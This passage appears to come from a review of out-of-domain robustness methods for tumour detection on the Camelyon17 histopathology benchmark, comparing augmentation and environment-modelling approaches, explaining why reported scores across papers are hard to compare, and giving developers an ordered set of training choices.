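Other recent methods add different information. In *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) split an image into waves of different frequencies and mix the waves' strengths, which carry much of the colour and contrast, with those of an image from another domain. They keep the waves' positions, which preserve the shapes, and then blend in some of the other image's pixels. This beat generic methods by 4.9 points on Camelyon17 and needs no knowledge of dyes, but it needs unlabelled images from the test hospital. In *Are nuclear masks all you need for improved out-of-domain generalisation?*, Tomar, Binder and Kleppe propose adding another piece of task knowledge by focusing the network on cell nuclei.

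Hospital labels may still be useful. In *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026), a method that models the differences between environments had the highest accuracy at held-out hospitals. All the methods compared used the same small network, so the result is about the training objective and doesn't show whether that objective would improve a large pretrained model.

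The best of these accuracies are now around 97%, compared with 70.3% for the original baseline.

### Which scores can be compared

Most of that 27-point rise cannot be credited to a single method, because the starting networks also changed. Gao and colleagues' comparison of augmentations is the cleanest, since only the augmentation and its settings varied. Zheng and colleagues say their results are not a standard WILDS leaderboard entry, because they use features pretrained on outside data.

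Even the same baseline scores differently across studies. DenseNet-121 with ordinary training (ERM) scored 70.3% in *WILDS*, 65.2% in Gao and colleagues' experiments and possibly as low as 67.3% in a single run in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*. A new method that scores 72% could therefore appear about 2 to 7 points better than ERM, depending on which baseline figure its developers quote.

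The papers also chose their models differently. *WILDS* and Gao and colleagues used data from the fourth hospital to choose models, whereas *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* used only data from the training hospitals. Teney and colleagues' 82.5% comes from the best of 12 models, chosen using labels from the test hospital. Methods that use unlabelled test images, such as Wang and colleagues', solve an easier problem than methods that use no data from the new hospital.

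AUROC and accuracy also can't be compared directly. Koyun's AUROC of 0.996 for Virchow2 does not mean 99.6% accuracy, and the two measures differ widely for the approximate Gaussian process.

### The choices in order

For a developer with labelled slides from a few hospitals, these results suggest the following order.

1. Set aside one hospital for choosing models and another for the final score, and train every candidate with several seeds. This arrangement has failed if the models that do best at the first hospital do not also do well on a small labelled sample from the hospital where the detector will be used.
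2. Start from a network pretrained on tissue and train a simple classifier on its features. A low AUROC at the validation hospital means that the features do not transfer. Koyun found another warning sign: when AUROC was below about 0.85, adding labels from the training hospital usually made the probabilities at the new hospital less reliable. If AUROC is high but accuracy is low, keep the features and correct the threshold.
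3. Add stain augmentation. It is too strong if pathologists who see only the altered patches give different diagnoses. If changing the stain hardly affects the model's answers even before this step, stain is probably not the cause of the remaining errors.
4. Add rotated and flipped copies, or use an equivariant network if training from scratch on a small dataset. There is little to gain if the answers already stay the same when patches are turned.
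5. Try objectives that compare hospitals last, preferably with many more than three hospitals. Drop the penalty if its average accuracy at the validation hospital, over several seeds, is no better than ERM's. If accuracy falls mainly for patients with one stage of cancer, the penalty is probably removing features that the diagnosis needs.
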